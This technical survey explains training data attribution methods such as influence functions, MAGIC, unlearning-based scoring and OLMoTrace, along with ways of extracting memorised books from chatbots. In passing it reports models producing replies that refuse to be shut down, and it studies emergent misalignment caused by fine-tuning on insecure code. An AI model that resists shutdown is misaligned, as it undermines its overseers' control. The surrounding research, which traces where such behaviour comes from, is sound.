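The Hessian H has one entry for each pair of parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, which makes the matrix far too large to store, let alone invert. But H⁻¹g_q is a single vector, so researchers can compute it once for each query and multiply it by the gradient of every training example. Koh and Liang approximated this vector without writing out H, by repeatedly multiplying H by a vector. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as a gradient, but a single query can require thousands of them.

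EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, replaces the repetitions with a simplified Hessian that is easy to invert. It treats the network's layers as independent, so each has its own block of the Hessian. Within a layer, the gradient for the weight between input i and output j is the product aᵢsⱼ, where aᵢ is the incoming activation and sⱼ is the gradient at the output. EK-FAC assumes that the a's vary independently of the s's, so the block factors into two much smaller matrices, one for the inputs and one for the outputs.

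A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its full block has about 280 trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have about 17 million each. The eigenvalue correction keeps the main directions given by these matrices and remeasures the curvature along each one, this time without assuming independence.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters, up from the previous record of 300 million. They checked the estimates against the proximal response rather than retraining, and found EK-FAC about as accurate as the repeated method and orders of magnitude faster. They left out the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and studied models before fine-tuning (later training on narrower data).

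Once the curvature was manageable, most of the computation went into the gradients of the training examples. Computing them for the whole corpus would take as much computation as pretraining, the main stage of training, and a simple implementation would repeat it for every query. Grosse and colleagues compressed the query gradients so that hundreds fitted in memory and could share one pass through the data. They scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, about 5 billion tokens in all. They also tried scoring only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this missed any influence from text that used different words.

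One query was a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training sequences shared little with the query beyond words such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a science fiction passage in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay.

But each sequence had little influence on its own. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and a score of 0.1 means that adding a copy of the sequence would make the whole reply only about 10% more likely. No sequence scored above 1 for any of the eight queries the researchers plotted. They concluded that the model had learned these replies from many examples together. Their search covered only a fraction of the corpus, so it may have missed stronger sources.

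### Compressing the gradients

Recomputing every training gradient for each new batch of queries is wasteful, and storing the gradients would take too much space. TRAK, a method from 2023, multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to produce a much shorter vector. These random projections roughly preserve the dot products between vectors, which the formula uses. After one pass through the training data, researchers can answer any number of queries from the stored vectors. They can also estimate a smaller Hessian from the same vectors.

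The random matrix can be enormous. Reducing the 17 million gradient entries of the layer above to 4,096 numbers would take a matrix of about 69 billion entries. LoGra and TrackStar (the method Chang and colleagues used to trace facts) instead compress the layer's inputs and outputs separately, for example from 4,096 numbers to 64 each. The result still has 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, but the two random matrices together have only about half a million entries.

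Longer vectors give better scores but take more space to store and more time to load. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) eases this trade-off by storing each compressed gradient as the product of a column and a row. For the layer in the example, that takes 64 + 64 = 128 numbers instead of 4,096. The compression loses information, but Li, Le and colleagues found that using the saved space for longer vectors improved the scores more than the lost information worsened them. They also keep only the main directions of the curvature.

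In one test on GPT-2, with 1,000 queries and 233,000 training examples, LoGra took 211 seconds and spent 96% of that time loading gradients. LoRIF took 7 seconds. LoRIF's largest test used a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Retraining a model of that size many times was infeasible, so Li and colleagues measured accuracy by training for one extra step on the top-ranked examples, as Chang and colleagues had done. LoRIF scored up to 2.2 times as high as LoGra while using less storage.

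### Sampling instead of inverting

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian influence functions, which do not require the Hessian. The method starts from the finished model and moves its parameters at random, while gradient steps on the training loss and a pull towards the starting point keep them from drifting far. Along the way, it repeatedly records the loss on every training example and every query. If the losses on training example z and query q tend to rise and fall together, z gets a high score for q.

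This works because the parameters wander furthest in flat directions. In a model with one parameter, the size of the wandering, measured as its variance, is about 1/(nH). A small move δ changes the two losses by g_zδ and g_qδ, so their covariance, which measures how far they vary together, is about

g_q × g_z / (nH)

This is the original formula, obtained without inverting H. It remains defined even when H has no inverse, because the pull towards the starting point limits movement in directions where the loss is flat. Full covariances also capture some of the nonlinear effects that the linear approximation misses.

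Kreer and colleagues tested the method on a small image classifier by retraining the classifier on random subsets of its data. The method predicted the results about as well as EK-FAC but took about five times as long. It did worse than EK-FAC on a language model with only 14 million parameters, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling well. In their speed test, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest models, which had a few billion parameters. But they scored only 400 training sequences for 18 queries in that test and didn't check the scores by retraining.

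The advantage would probably disappear on a full corpus, because the model must reprocess every scored example at each stop, and the speed test used 2,000 stops. The method suits detailed questions about a small amount of text. For example, it can score every pair of tokens at once, and it linked "3" with "three" and "She" with the French "elle". In slides from 2026, Kreer and colleagues put its limits at about 50 million tokens and 3 billion parameters.

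### How much of the training data researchers have scored

Most demonstrations on large models have scored far less than the 100 billion to 100 trillion tokens in most pretraining corpora:

| Work | Largest model | Training data scored |
|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion parameters | at least 10 million sequences, about 5 billion tokens |
| Chang and colleagues | 8 billion | 365 million passages, the whole training set |
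| Kreer and colleagues | about 3 billion | up to about 50 million tokens |
| Li and colleagues (LoRIF) | 70 billion | 3.8 million fine-tuning examples |

The 5 billion tokens of 2023 would be 5% of the smallest of these corpora and 0.005% of the largest. Model size alone is a poor measure of progress. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran attribution on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four graphics processors, but each run scored only 512 sequences. Sindlinger and colleagues used models the size of GPT-2 and still scored only a sample of 5 million sentences, because scoring the full corpus would have taken too much computation.

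The obstacle seems to be the cost of computing and storage more than any limit in principle. Ten trillion tokens make about 20 billion sequences of 512 tokens. If a model had 200 layers like the one above, and each number took two bytes, storing LoRIF's 128 numbers per layer for every sequence would take about a petabyte, which a large data centre can hold. Computing the gradients would take roughly as much compute as another pretraining run. A leading developer could probably afford that if it had a strong reason. An outsider would also need the model's parameters and its training data. The resulting scores would still be estimates of the proximal response.

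### Tracing a concept or circuit to its data

The formula works for any quantity that changes smoothly with the parameters, so the query can be activity inside the model instead of an answer. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the query's gradient with the gradient of v·h, where h is the activation vector at some layer and v is a direction that represents a concept, such as "evil". The direction can come from a probe or a sparse autoencoder. The paper does this because scores for a single answer tend to favour training examples that share its wording, while a researcher may care about a trait that many differently worded answers would show.

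They tested this on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more widely. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained misaligned opinions, wrong medical advice, insecure code or faulty arithmetic. They then scored the examples, removed the top-ranked ones, fine-tuned again, and had another language model rate how evil the answers were. Removing the top-ranked examples substantially lowered the rating whichever method had ranked them, and Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. The retraining makes this good evidence, but only about groups of examples in small fine-tuning sets.

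Concept Influence took about as long as an ordinary influence function, roughly 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples. A shortcut that multiplies each example's activations by v took 57 seconds, and in many settings did about as well as ordinary influence functions. Kowal and colleagues derive it from the full formula by replacing the Hessian and other terms with the identity matrix, then dropping the comparison with what the model would have written anyway. The shortcut therefore measures similarity in the model's internal representation. This similarity can still predict causal influence, but the only evidence that it does comes from the retraining.

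*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) applies the formula to a single component of a network. It scores each training example by its effect on how well that component performs its function, and computes the gradients and Hessian only for the component's parameters. The paper mainly studies induction heads, which are parts of attention layers that help a model continue repeated patterns. If "Curie" followed "Marie" earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Curie" more likely the next time "Marie" appears.

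They worked with Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters, whose training data and settings are public. Scoring the whole corpus was infeasible, so they scored only the data from the part of training in which the heads form. They then repeated that part without the highest-scoring examples, at most 10% of the total, and the heads formed later or more weakly. Duplicating those examples made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random examples had almost no effect. The highest-scoring examples were often repetitive code or markup, and one was a repeated, meaningless string of letters.

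However, the heads eventually reached similar strength whether the researchers removed or duplicated those examples. Even when they randomly discarded 95% of the examples during training, the heads still developed to some extent. The high-scoring data affected when the heads formed, but the model could learn the same thing from many other examples. An attribution score can therefore correctly identify the data that drove learning at one stage of training, even if the finished model would have been much the same without it.

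## Estimating influence by retraining, replaying or unlearning

Influence functions start from the finished model and estimate the proximal response, which can differ greatly from the result of retraining. Other methods are meant to approximate retraining more closely, but they usually need more computing resources. Researchers can train many models on subsets of the data, retrace the original training run step by step, or train the finished model a little further so that it forgets something.

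### Datamodels

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced datamodels in 2022. To build one, researchers draw many random subsets of the training set, train a model on each, and record the behaviour of interest f. They then fit a linear formula that predicts f from the contents of the subset:

f ≈ b + τ₁w₁ + τ₂w₂ + … + τₙwₙ

Here wᵢ is 1 if the subset contains example i and 0 if it doesn't, b is a constant, and τᵢ is the example's score. Each trained model provides evidence about every example, unlike a model retrained with only one example removed.

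It also gives a different answer when sources are redundant. Take the two Curie biographies again, either of which is enough for the model to answer "Warsaw", and let f be 1 for that answer and 0 for any other. If each subset has an even chance of including each biography, the best linear fit is

f ≈ 0.25 + 0.5w₁ + 0.5w₂

Both biographies now score 0.5 because half of the subsets that contain one lack the other, even though each has a leave-one-out effect of zero. But the scores depend on the size of the subsets. If each subset keeps 99% of the data, the other biography is nearly always present and both scores fall to 0.01. The formula is also only an approximation. When both biographies are present, it predicts 1.25, but the true value is 1.

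### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers also use retrained models to test other attribution methods, usually with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They retrain the model without random groups of examples, one group at a time, and measure how the loss on a query changes. They then predict each change by adding up the method's scores for the removed examples. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and measured changes, which compares only their order.

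Suppose a method predicts that removing document A would raise the loss on "Warsaw" by 0.3, removing B would raise it by 0.1, removing C would do nothing, and removing D would lower it by 0.1. Four rounds of retraining might give these results:

| Removed | Predicted change | Measured change | Predicted rank | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.4 | 0.05 | 1 | 2 |
| A and D | 0.2 | 0.06 | 2 | 1 |
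| B and C | 0.1 | 0.01 | 3 | 3 |
| C and D | −0.1 | −0.02 | 4 | 4 |

With m groups and a difference d between each pair of ranks, the correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (m(m² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × 15) = 0.8

This score is high even though the method's predictions are several times too large. In practice, researchers use more groups and average over many queries. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), Chen, Golubovic and colleagues retrained 300 times, removing a random 1% or 5% of the data each time. Because the groups are random, a good LDS is only weak evidence that a method can predict the effect of removing related examples together, such as everything by one painter.

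### Simulating the subsets

In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) try to get the benefit of subset experiments without training a model for each subset. They leave the original language model unchanged and, for each subset, learn a small adjustment to the model's output, computed from the activations in a late layer. They train each adjustment to improve predictions on its subset's text, leave predictions on other text nearly unchanged, and combine additively with the other adjustments. For a new query, they apply each adjustment and record the change in loss.

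The next step is to estimate each example's score from the changes recorded for the subsets. If effects add up, the recorded changes y satisfy y ≈ Mw, where w contains the unknown scores and M is a table of ones and zeros showing which examples are in which subsets. The largest experiment had 1,000 subsets and about 11.4 million examples, so infinitely many sets of scores would fit. Dagli and colleagues choose one in which nearly all the scores are zero. They borrow this approach from compressive sensing, a technique for reconstructing a signal from few measurements. If only 50 examples mattered and their effects added exactly, the method would need on the order of 50 × ln(11,400,000/50), or about 617, subsets.

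Dagli and colleagues use the adjustments in place of retraining but fit them without any retrained models, so they need to test how well the adjustments match retraining. On language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, STRIDE had an LDS of 0.16 to 0.18, the best of the methods they compared. LoGra's was 0.11 to 0.13. But a rank correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the ranks. When they trained the model for one extra step on the top-ranked examples, the effect on the query was almost the same as with random examples.

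To test how well STRIDE and LoGra find planted sources, Dagli and colleagues trained a small model on copies of maths problems from a benchmark, then looked for each problem's copy among the most extreme scores. STRIDE found 33% of the copies and LoGra found 62%, but together they found 74%, so the two methods pick up partly different signals.

Individual results are hard to interpret at this level of accuracy. OLMo 2 7B, an open language model, completed "When humans try to shut me down, I will" with a refusal to be shut down. The source STRIDE ranked as most influential was advice to federal contractors about a US government shutdown. That advice may have influenced the completion, or STRIDE may have just matched the word "shutdown".

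### Following the training path

A record of the training run contains information that the finished model lacks, including which examples were in each batch and what the parameters were at the time. If a batch contains only the example z, the training step moves the parameters by −ηg_z, which lowers the loss on a query q by about ηg_q·g_z. TracIn (2020) adds up this quantity over a few checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training.

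TracIn ignores how later training steps change the effect of an earlier one. Suppose leaving z out of one step shifts the parameters by δ. The next step's gradient then differs by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian of the loss, so with step size η the shift becomes (I − ηH)δ. With one parameter, a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, each step keeps 80% of the shift, and 11% remains after ten steps. In a flat direction, the shift lasts until the end of training. Unrolled differentiation accounts for these changes by multiplying the factors together over the whole run.

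There is a neat connection with the influence formula. If z is in every batch, the remaining shifts add up to a multiple of

0.1 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5

This is 1/H, the same factor that influence functions use. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proved a version of this for neural networks. If the step size shrinks suitably and training settles into a minimum, the unrolled effect converges to the influence formula, except for a component in directions where the loss is flat. In a small test, the two predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. Influence functions are therefore a shortcut for runs that have converged, but training of large language models usually stops earlier.

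Multiplying the factors for every step takes a lot of computation, so SOURCE (Bae, Grosse and two colleagues, 2024) divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each one. MAGIC goes through every step.

| Method | What it stores | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | A few checkpoints | Gradients for every training example at each checkpoint, reusable for other queries |
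| SOURCE | A few checkpoints and a curvature estimate for each segment | Several times as much as an influence function |
| MAGIC | Some checkpoints, the batch order and the random settings | Three to five training runs for each query |

### How close MAGIC comes to retraining

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gives each training example a weight in the loss, normally 1, and computes exactly how a slight change in each weight would affect the trained model's loss on the query. The calculation works backwards through training, starting with the gradient of the query's loss at the final parameters. It combines this gradient with those of the last batch to get the contribution of each example in that batch. It then adjusts the query's gradient for the effect of that training step and repeats the process for the step before. One pass back through training scores every training example, but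 only for one query.

This requires the parameters at every step, and storing them all would take far too much space. *GUILD* (2026), a robotics paper that uses MAGIC, describes how to avoid this by saving some checkpoints and rerunning the steps between them when needed.

When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets from the training data of a small image classifier, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, while earlier methods reached about 0.25. On fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the other methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes accurately, whereas the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC were of the wrong order of magnitude.

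MAGIC is still a linear approximation around the original training set, so it becomes less accurate as more data is removed. Chen and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.91 for image classifiers with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a small language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from short stories, the LDS was above 0.99 in both cases.

The other limitation is the computation needed for each query. For one query on the image classifier, MAGIC was 20 to 100 times faster than TRAK or EK-FAC, but those methods can reuse most of their work for the next query. Tracing a single answer from a large language model to its pretraining data with MAGIC would take as much computation as three to five pretraining runs. Chen and colleagues reduce the computation per query by combining the gradients of several queries before each backward pass. With 100 passes for 500 queries and 1%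 of the data removed, their best method had an LDS of 0.45 on the image classifiers and 0.55 on the short stories, about half of what 500 separate passes achieve.

MAGIC also needs training to be smooth, meaning that slightly changing an example's weight changes the outcome in a regular way. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard training procedures aren't smooth. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then MAGIC can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps. Their tests on language models covered only fine-tuning, so they didn't trace anything the models learned in pretraining.

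### Errors along the path

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, looked for the sources of error in methods that follow the training path. They left an example out of one training step, reran the rest of training, and compared the change in loss with the estimate. They sort the errors into three types:

- The formula describes a different training procedure from the one that developers used.
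- The formula approximates the effect of each step with a straight line.
- Rounding and small hardware variations make even identical reruns differ slightly.

The most damaging mismatch was in the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Existing formulas assume the simple rule θ′ = θ − ηg, but most modern models use AdamW, which also carries over part of earlier gradients and scales the step separately for each parameter. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW and compared it with the formula for the simple rule at several step sizes. For GPT-2, the AdamW formula raised the correlation between predictions and actual reruns from 0.37 to 0.73 at the largest step size and from 0.48 to 0.84 at the smallest. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.28 and from 0.33 to 0.67, respectively.

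Most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation. This error grows with step size and accumulates over the rest of the run. Estimates for the last few steps ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly, even with large steps. Examples from early in a long run with large steps are therefore the hardest to handle, which makes it difficult to attribute what a language model learned early in pretraining. MAGIC, which Deng and colleagues did not analyse, avoids the mismatch by following the actual optimizer, but it also uses a straight-line approximation.

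### Unlearning a group of training examples

Machine unlearning means training a finished model further so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, ICML 2026) uses it to estimate the influence of whole groups of training images, such as those in one artistic style. For each group, the method copies an image model and trains the copy to shift its response to the group's images towards what the remaining data would produce, while keeping its noise predictions on the remaining images close to the original model's.

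They then compare how well the two models account for a generated image x:

score of group k = ELBO(x, original model) − ELBO(x, copy without k)

The ELBO is a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability a model gives the image, and it takes much less computation than the probability itself. A large positive score means that the model explains the image less well after unlearning the group. After preparing the copies, the researchers can score any number of images without further training.

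On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this was about 100 times faster than retraining without each class. It identified the most influential group more reliably than image similarity or methods that score individual examples. The evidence for artistic styles in Stable Diffusion is weaker because the reference models started from a fixed pretrained model. They show the effect of omitting a style from the later training, but not what the pretrained model had already learned about it.

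The copy also shares a weakness of the proximal response. Because of the second training aim, the copy tends to keep whatever the model learned from a painter's work about other people's paintings.

### Unlearning the output

Preparing a copy for every training example would be hopeless, but researchers can reverse the procedure. They make the model forget the generated output, then check which training examples it now predicts differently. The influence formula explains why this can work. Moving the parameters by a small amount αH⁻¹g_q, which raises the loss on the output q, changes the loss on a training example z by about

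α × g_zᵀH⁻¹g_q

Apart from the constant, this is the influence of z on q, since swapping the two gradients doesn't change the result. The method needs only the training examples' losses before and after, not their gradients.

*Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) develops MUCS, an unlearning method for image models. MUCS beat every method in the comparison on all the paper's similarity metrics and ran 1.5 to 2.9 times faster than the influence-function and unlearning methods tested. Replacing its rule for when to stop unlearning with a fixed number of steps lowered performance by more than 4%, and changes to how it calculates the scores lowered performance the most.

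For text, *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) updates two copies of the model, one for ten steps that make the generated text less likely and the other for ten steps that make it more likely. The score of a training passage is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies. The method approximates the curvature separately for each parameter, which is much cruder than EK-FAC.

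They trained small GPT-2-style models on Wikipedia abstracts and on books from Project Gutenberg. To test the scores, they trained each model for one extra step on the top-ranked passages and measured how far the probability of the generated text moved in either direction. For the Wikipedia model, the top three passages moved it by 101% on average. Passages from the keyword search BM25 moved it by 91%, and those from TrackStar by 6%. Most of the success came from making the text less likely, which scored 83% on its own.

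The poor result for TrackStar is surprising, because Chang and colleagues found that its passages had more effect than those from keyword search. But Berdoz and colleagues used much smaller models, left out part of TrackStar's curvature correction, and counted decreases in probability as well as increases, so the two results are not directly comparable. They also checked their own method by retraining without its top-ranked passages. This raised the loss more than removing the passages chosen by the other methods, but they tried it on only four generated texts.

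Each query requires running the entire training set through both copies. That would take roughly two-thirds as much computation as one training pass over the data, so for a large language model the method is not much more practical than MAGIC.

### When a new random seed changes more than the data

Retraining itself is an unsteady standard, because a new random seed produces a different model even from the same data. If p is a method's prediction and f is the result of one retraining run, the average squared error over many seeds is

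(p − average of f)² + variance of f

Attribution can reduce only the first term, because the variance doesn't depend on the prediction.

With large training sets, the variance can easily hide the effect of one example. Suppose changing the seed typically moves the loss on a query by 0.05, and removing one document raises the average loss by 0.001. Researchers would need about 20,000 runs with the document and 20,000 without it for the difference in average loss to be twice its standard error.

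Ilyas and Engstrom deal with this by fixing the seed. They ask how one specific model would have turned out with different data, which is a question with a definite answer. But fixing the seed helps less than it seems to if training isn't smooth, because removing one example can then change the course of the run, much as a new seed would.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead treat training as a random draw from a distribution of possible models, which the dataset determines. An example's influence is the difference between the distributions with and without it. Researchers can compare their averages, their variances, or the Wasserstein distance between them, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to match the other. The LDS already fits this view when researchers average over seeds, since it then tests predictions of the average effect.

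The choice of measure can change which example counts as most influential. In a small artificial regression problem, removing one data point moved the average prediction the most, while removing another moved it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also found images of handwritten digits whose removal mainly reduced the variance, and confirmed this by retraining.

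On this view, a poor match with leave-one-out retraining doesn't prove that an attribution method has failed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy", and show that common methods can approximate the distribution of retrained models even when they cannot predict an individual run. This is reasonable, but it changes what an attribution score means, and an engineer who wants to fix a particular model needs to know about the run that produced it. A single rerun without the painter's work could be misleading, because the picture might change just as much with a new seed. To separate her influence from chance, researchers would have to compare the range of pictures produced by many models trained with and without her paintings.

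## Searching the training data for matches to an output

Retraining, replaying and unlearning are all impractical for tracing one answer to a full pretraining corpus. Searching the training data for text, images or music that resembles the output takes much less computation. Because the search measures similarity, it needs no gradients and usually doesn't need the model, so it can cover trillions of tokens in seconds. But some matches are much better evidence than others that the model learned from the matching example.

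### Exact matches in OLMoTrace

OLMoTrace is a tool from Ai2 that highlights the parts of a chatbot's answer that occur word for word in its training data. It searches all 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) used to train the open model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, including those from the later stages of training (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025).

The average answer in the developers' speed test had 458 tokens, which makes about 105,000 possible spans of text. Checking each span against the whole corpus would take far too long, so the developers build a sorted index beforehand, called a suffix array. It lists every position in the training data, ordered by the text that starts there, like entries in a dictionary. To look up a phrase, the software checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. About 40 steps are enough for a trillion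 positions.

Suppose the answer contains "Curie was born in the city of Warsaw". Near the place where those words would go, the sorted list might look like this:

| Training text | Opening words shared with the answer |
|---|---|
| Curie was a physicist | 2 |
| Curie was born in Poland | 4 |
| *(the answer would go here)* | |
| Curie was born in the spring of | 5 |
| Curie won two Nobel Prizes | 1 |

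The longest match is always next to the place where the answer would go, so one search finds it. In this example, the longest match is "Curie was born in the". OLMoTrace runs this search from every starting point in the answer and drops any match that lies inside a longer one. Matches must consist of whole words and can't continue past the end of a sentence.

Many of the remaining matches are stock phrases. To find the distinctive ones, OLMoTrace multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. For example, if each word is one token and "in", "the", "city" and "of" make up 2%, 5%, 0.03% and 3% of the corpus, the product for "in the city of" is 9 × 10⁻⁹. If "radium", "and" and "polonium" make up 0.0001%, 2.5% and 0.00001%, the product for "radium and polonium" is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, so OLMoTrace treats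 that phrase as much more distinctive, even though it is shorter. With this rule, the top document was relevant to the conversation 64% of the time, compared with 57% when the developers ranked matches by length.

For each match, the tool then retrieves up to ten documents, choosing at random if there are more. It merges overlapping matches and duplicate documents, and ranks the documents by how well they fit the whole conversation. Finding the matches and retrieving the documents took an average of 4.46 seconds on a machine without graphics processors.

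Ai2 can offer this to the public because it publishes the full training data. A company with a closed model could build the same index for its own use, but outsiders could not.

### Ranking documents by shared words

Exact matching fails when the wording changes slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than another search method on a measure that rewards ranking the true source near the top. Each renamed variable breaks the match into short pieces that also occur in many other programs.

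BM25, which OLMoTrace uses for its final ranking, is more forgiving because it ignores word order and only counts shared words. In a common version, each word of the query adds the following to the score of a document of average length:

ln(1 + (N − n + ½) / (n + ½)) × f(k + 1) / (f + k)

N is the number of documents, n is how many of them contain the word, and f is how often the word occurs in the document being scored. The constant k is often 1.2. The first factor gives rare words more weight. In a collection of a million documents, it is 9.2 for a word found in 100 of them, such as "Curie", and 1.6 for a word found in 200,000, such as "born". The second factor limits the effect of repetition. It is 1 for one occurrence, 1.96 for ten, and never more than 2.2. A document that contains "Curie" and "born" once each therefore scores 10.8, while one that contains "born" ten times but doesn't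 contain "Curie" scores 3.2. The full formula also reduces the scores of long documents.

BM25 would give a high score to the sentence saying that Curie's elder sister was born in Warsaw when the query is about Marie. It would give a score close to zero to a passage saying that the discoverer of radium came from Poland's capital, though that passage supports the answer. Even so, Chang and colleagues found that BM25 retrieved supporting passages more often than their gradient method did.

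### Comparing representations

To find resemblances in meaning, style or sound, researchers use an encoder, a neural network that turns each text, image or recording into a vector called an embedding. They embed the whole training set once, embed the output, and look for its nearest neighbours. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

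Barnett, García and Pardo (2024), in *Exploring Musical Roots*, searched a collection of more than five million song clips for matches to generated music. In an example from their *Exploring musical roots an audio walkthrough*, they gave the music model VampNet the jazz track "Bossa Nova Party" as its prompt. The new track had a similarity of 0.748 to the prompt, compared with an average of 0.165 to 1,000 random training songs. The closest matches in the training data were more similar to the new track than the prompt was, even though VampNet had worked from the prompt.

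Baselines also matter when comparing models. In *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), one music generator's outputs were closer in style to their prompts than another's, with similarity scores of 0.652 and 0.582. But the first generator's outputs were also closer to unrelated prompts, at 0.264 against 0.124, because they all sounded somewhat alike.

The choice of encoder largely determines what counts as similar. In *ARIA*, Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026) identify which musical aspects different encoders emphasize. *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning* (2025) cautions that a search with an outside encoder depends entirely on how that encoder represents music.

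Encoders can differ greatly in how many reproductions they find. Kim and colleagues generated 994 instrumental parts and used four encoders to search the training set for recordings that the model might have reproduced. Three of the paper's authors listened to the 171 parts that at least one encoder had flagged, and confirmed 32 reproductions. CLAP, a general-purpose audio encoder, found only one of them, and nearly everything it flagged only had a similar timbre. musicDNA, an encoder designed to recognise different versions of the same piece, found 29, along with 30 false alarms. The company that makes musicDNA ran the test. For 31 of the 32 reproductions, the matching recording was a second copy of the one the model had received as its prompt, so the test mainly shows which encoders can recognise nearly identical music.

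Researchers who have the model's parameters can use its own activations instead of an outside encoder. They run the model on the output and on each training passage, record the activation vector at some layer, and compare the vectors as before. This reflects distinctions that the model itself makes, but it still leaves out part of what determines causal influence. As in EK-FAC, the gradient for a layer's weights multiplies the incoming activations a by the output gradients s. For two examples, one token each, the dot product of these gradients is

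(a·a′) × (s·s′)

Comparing activations measures only the first factor. Suppose one training text says that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and another wrongly says Paris. If the words before the city's name are the same in both texts, the activations just before the name are identical. But training on the second text pushes the model towards "Paris", so s·s′ can be negative. A search by activations would rank both texts equally high as sources for "Warsaw", although the second made that answer less likely.

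### What a match establishes

A match is strong evidence of memorization when the model is very unlikely to have produced the same thing by other means. If a model that had never seen a passage could still guess each token with a probability of one half, its chance of guessing 50 in a row would be about 10⁻¹⁵. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers therefore accept exact matches of 50 tokens, or about 38 words, as strong evidence of memorization. Such a match also indicates that the passage was in the training data, even if the developer has never disclosed its contents. The passage must be distinctive, since a model can count from 1 to 50 without having memorized any particular list. It must also be absent from the prompt and from any web pages the chatbot looked up.

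Even a long match rarely identifies a single source. A famous paragraph from a novel may also appear in a pirated copy, a review and many fan pages. Removing any one of these from the training data might not change the output, as with the two biographies of Curie.

Shorter matches are much weaker evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates OLMoTrace with a generated biography of Celine Dion, whose matches include "Born on March 30, 1968, in" and "Her career took off when she won the 1988". The survey describes the process as identifying memorised content, which is too strong for phrases like these, because any two biographies of Dion might share them and a model that has learned the facts could generate the phrases without having memorised them.

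The same caution applies to two of Ai2's examples. OLMoTrace matched one line of a maths solution, calculating that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, to an identical line in the training data. But anyone who writes out that calculation correctly in the usual notation will produce the same line. In a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool matched "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of hobbit fan fiction. The line is famous from the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*, so it probably appears in many other places in the training data. Liu and colleagues use matching because they expect overlapping texts to be influential, but they warn users not to treat the matched documents as causes of the answer or as evidence that it is true.

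A shared style is still weaker evidence of influence, because thousands of works can have the same palette or chord progression. Even the closest matching image may have had little influence on the output, as with the painting by Thomas Jones.

### Extracting memorized text

Memorization means that a model's parameters encode particular training examples, and extraction means getting the model to reproduce them. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual extraction test for text. Researchers take 100 tokens from the training data, give the model the first 50, and check whether it continues with the other 50.

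Chatbots often don't continue a text in this way, so in August and September 2025 Ahmed and colleagues gave four commercial models the opening of a book, usually a sentence or two, and asked for an exact continuation. If the reply was close enough to the original, they kept asking the model to go on, without providing any more of the text. They then found the stretches of output that matched the book, joined those separated by a few words, discarded any that were still shorter than 100 words, and divided the number of matching words in the rest by the length of the book.

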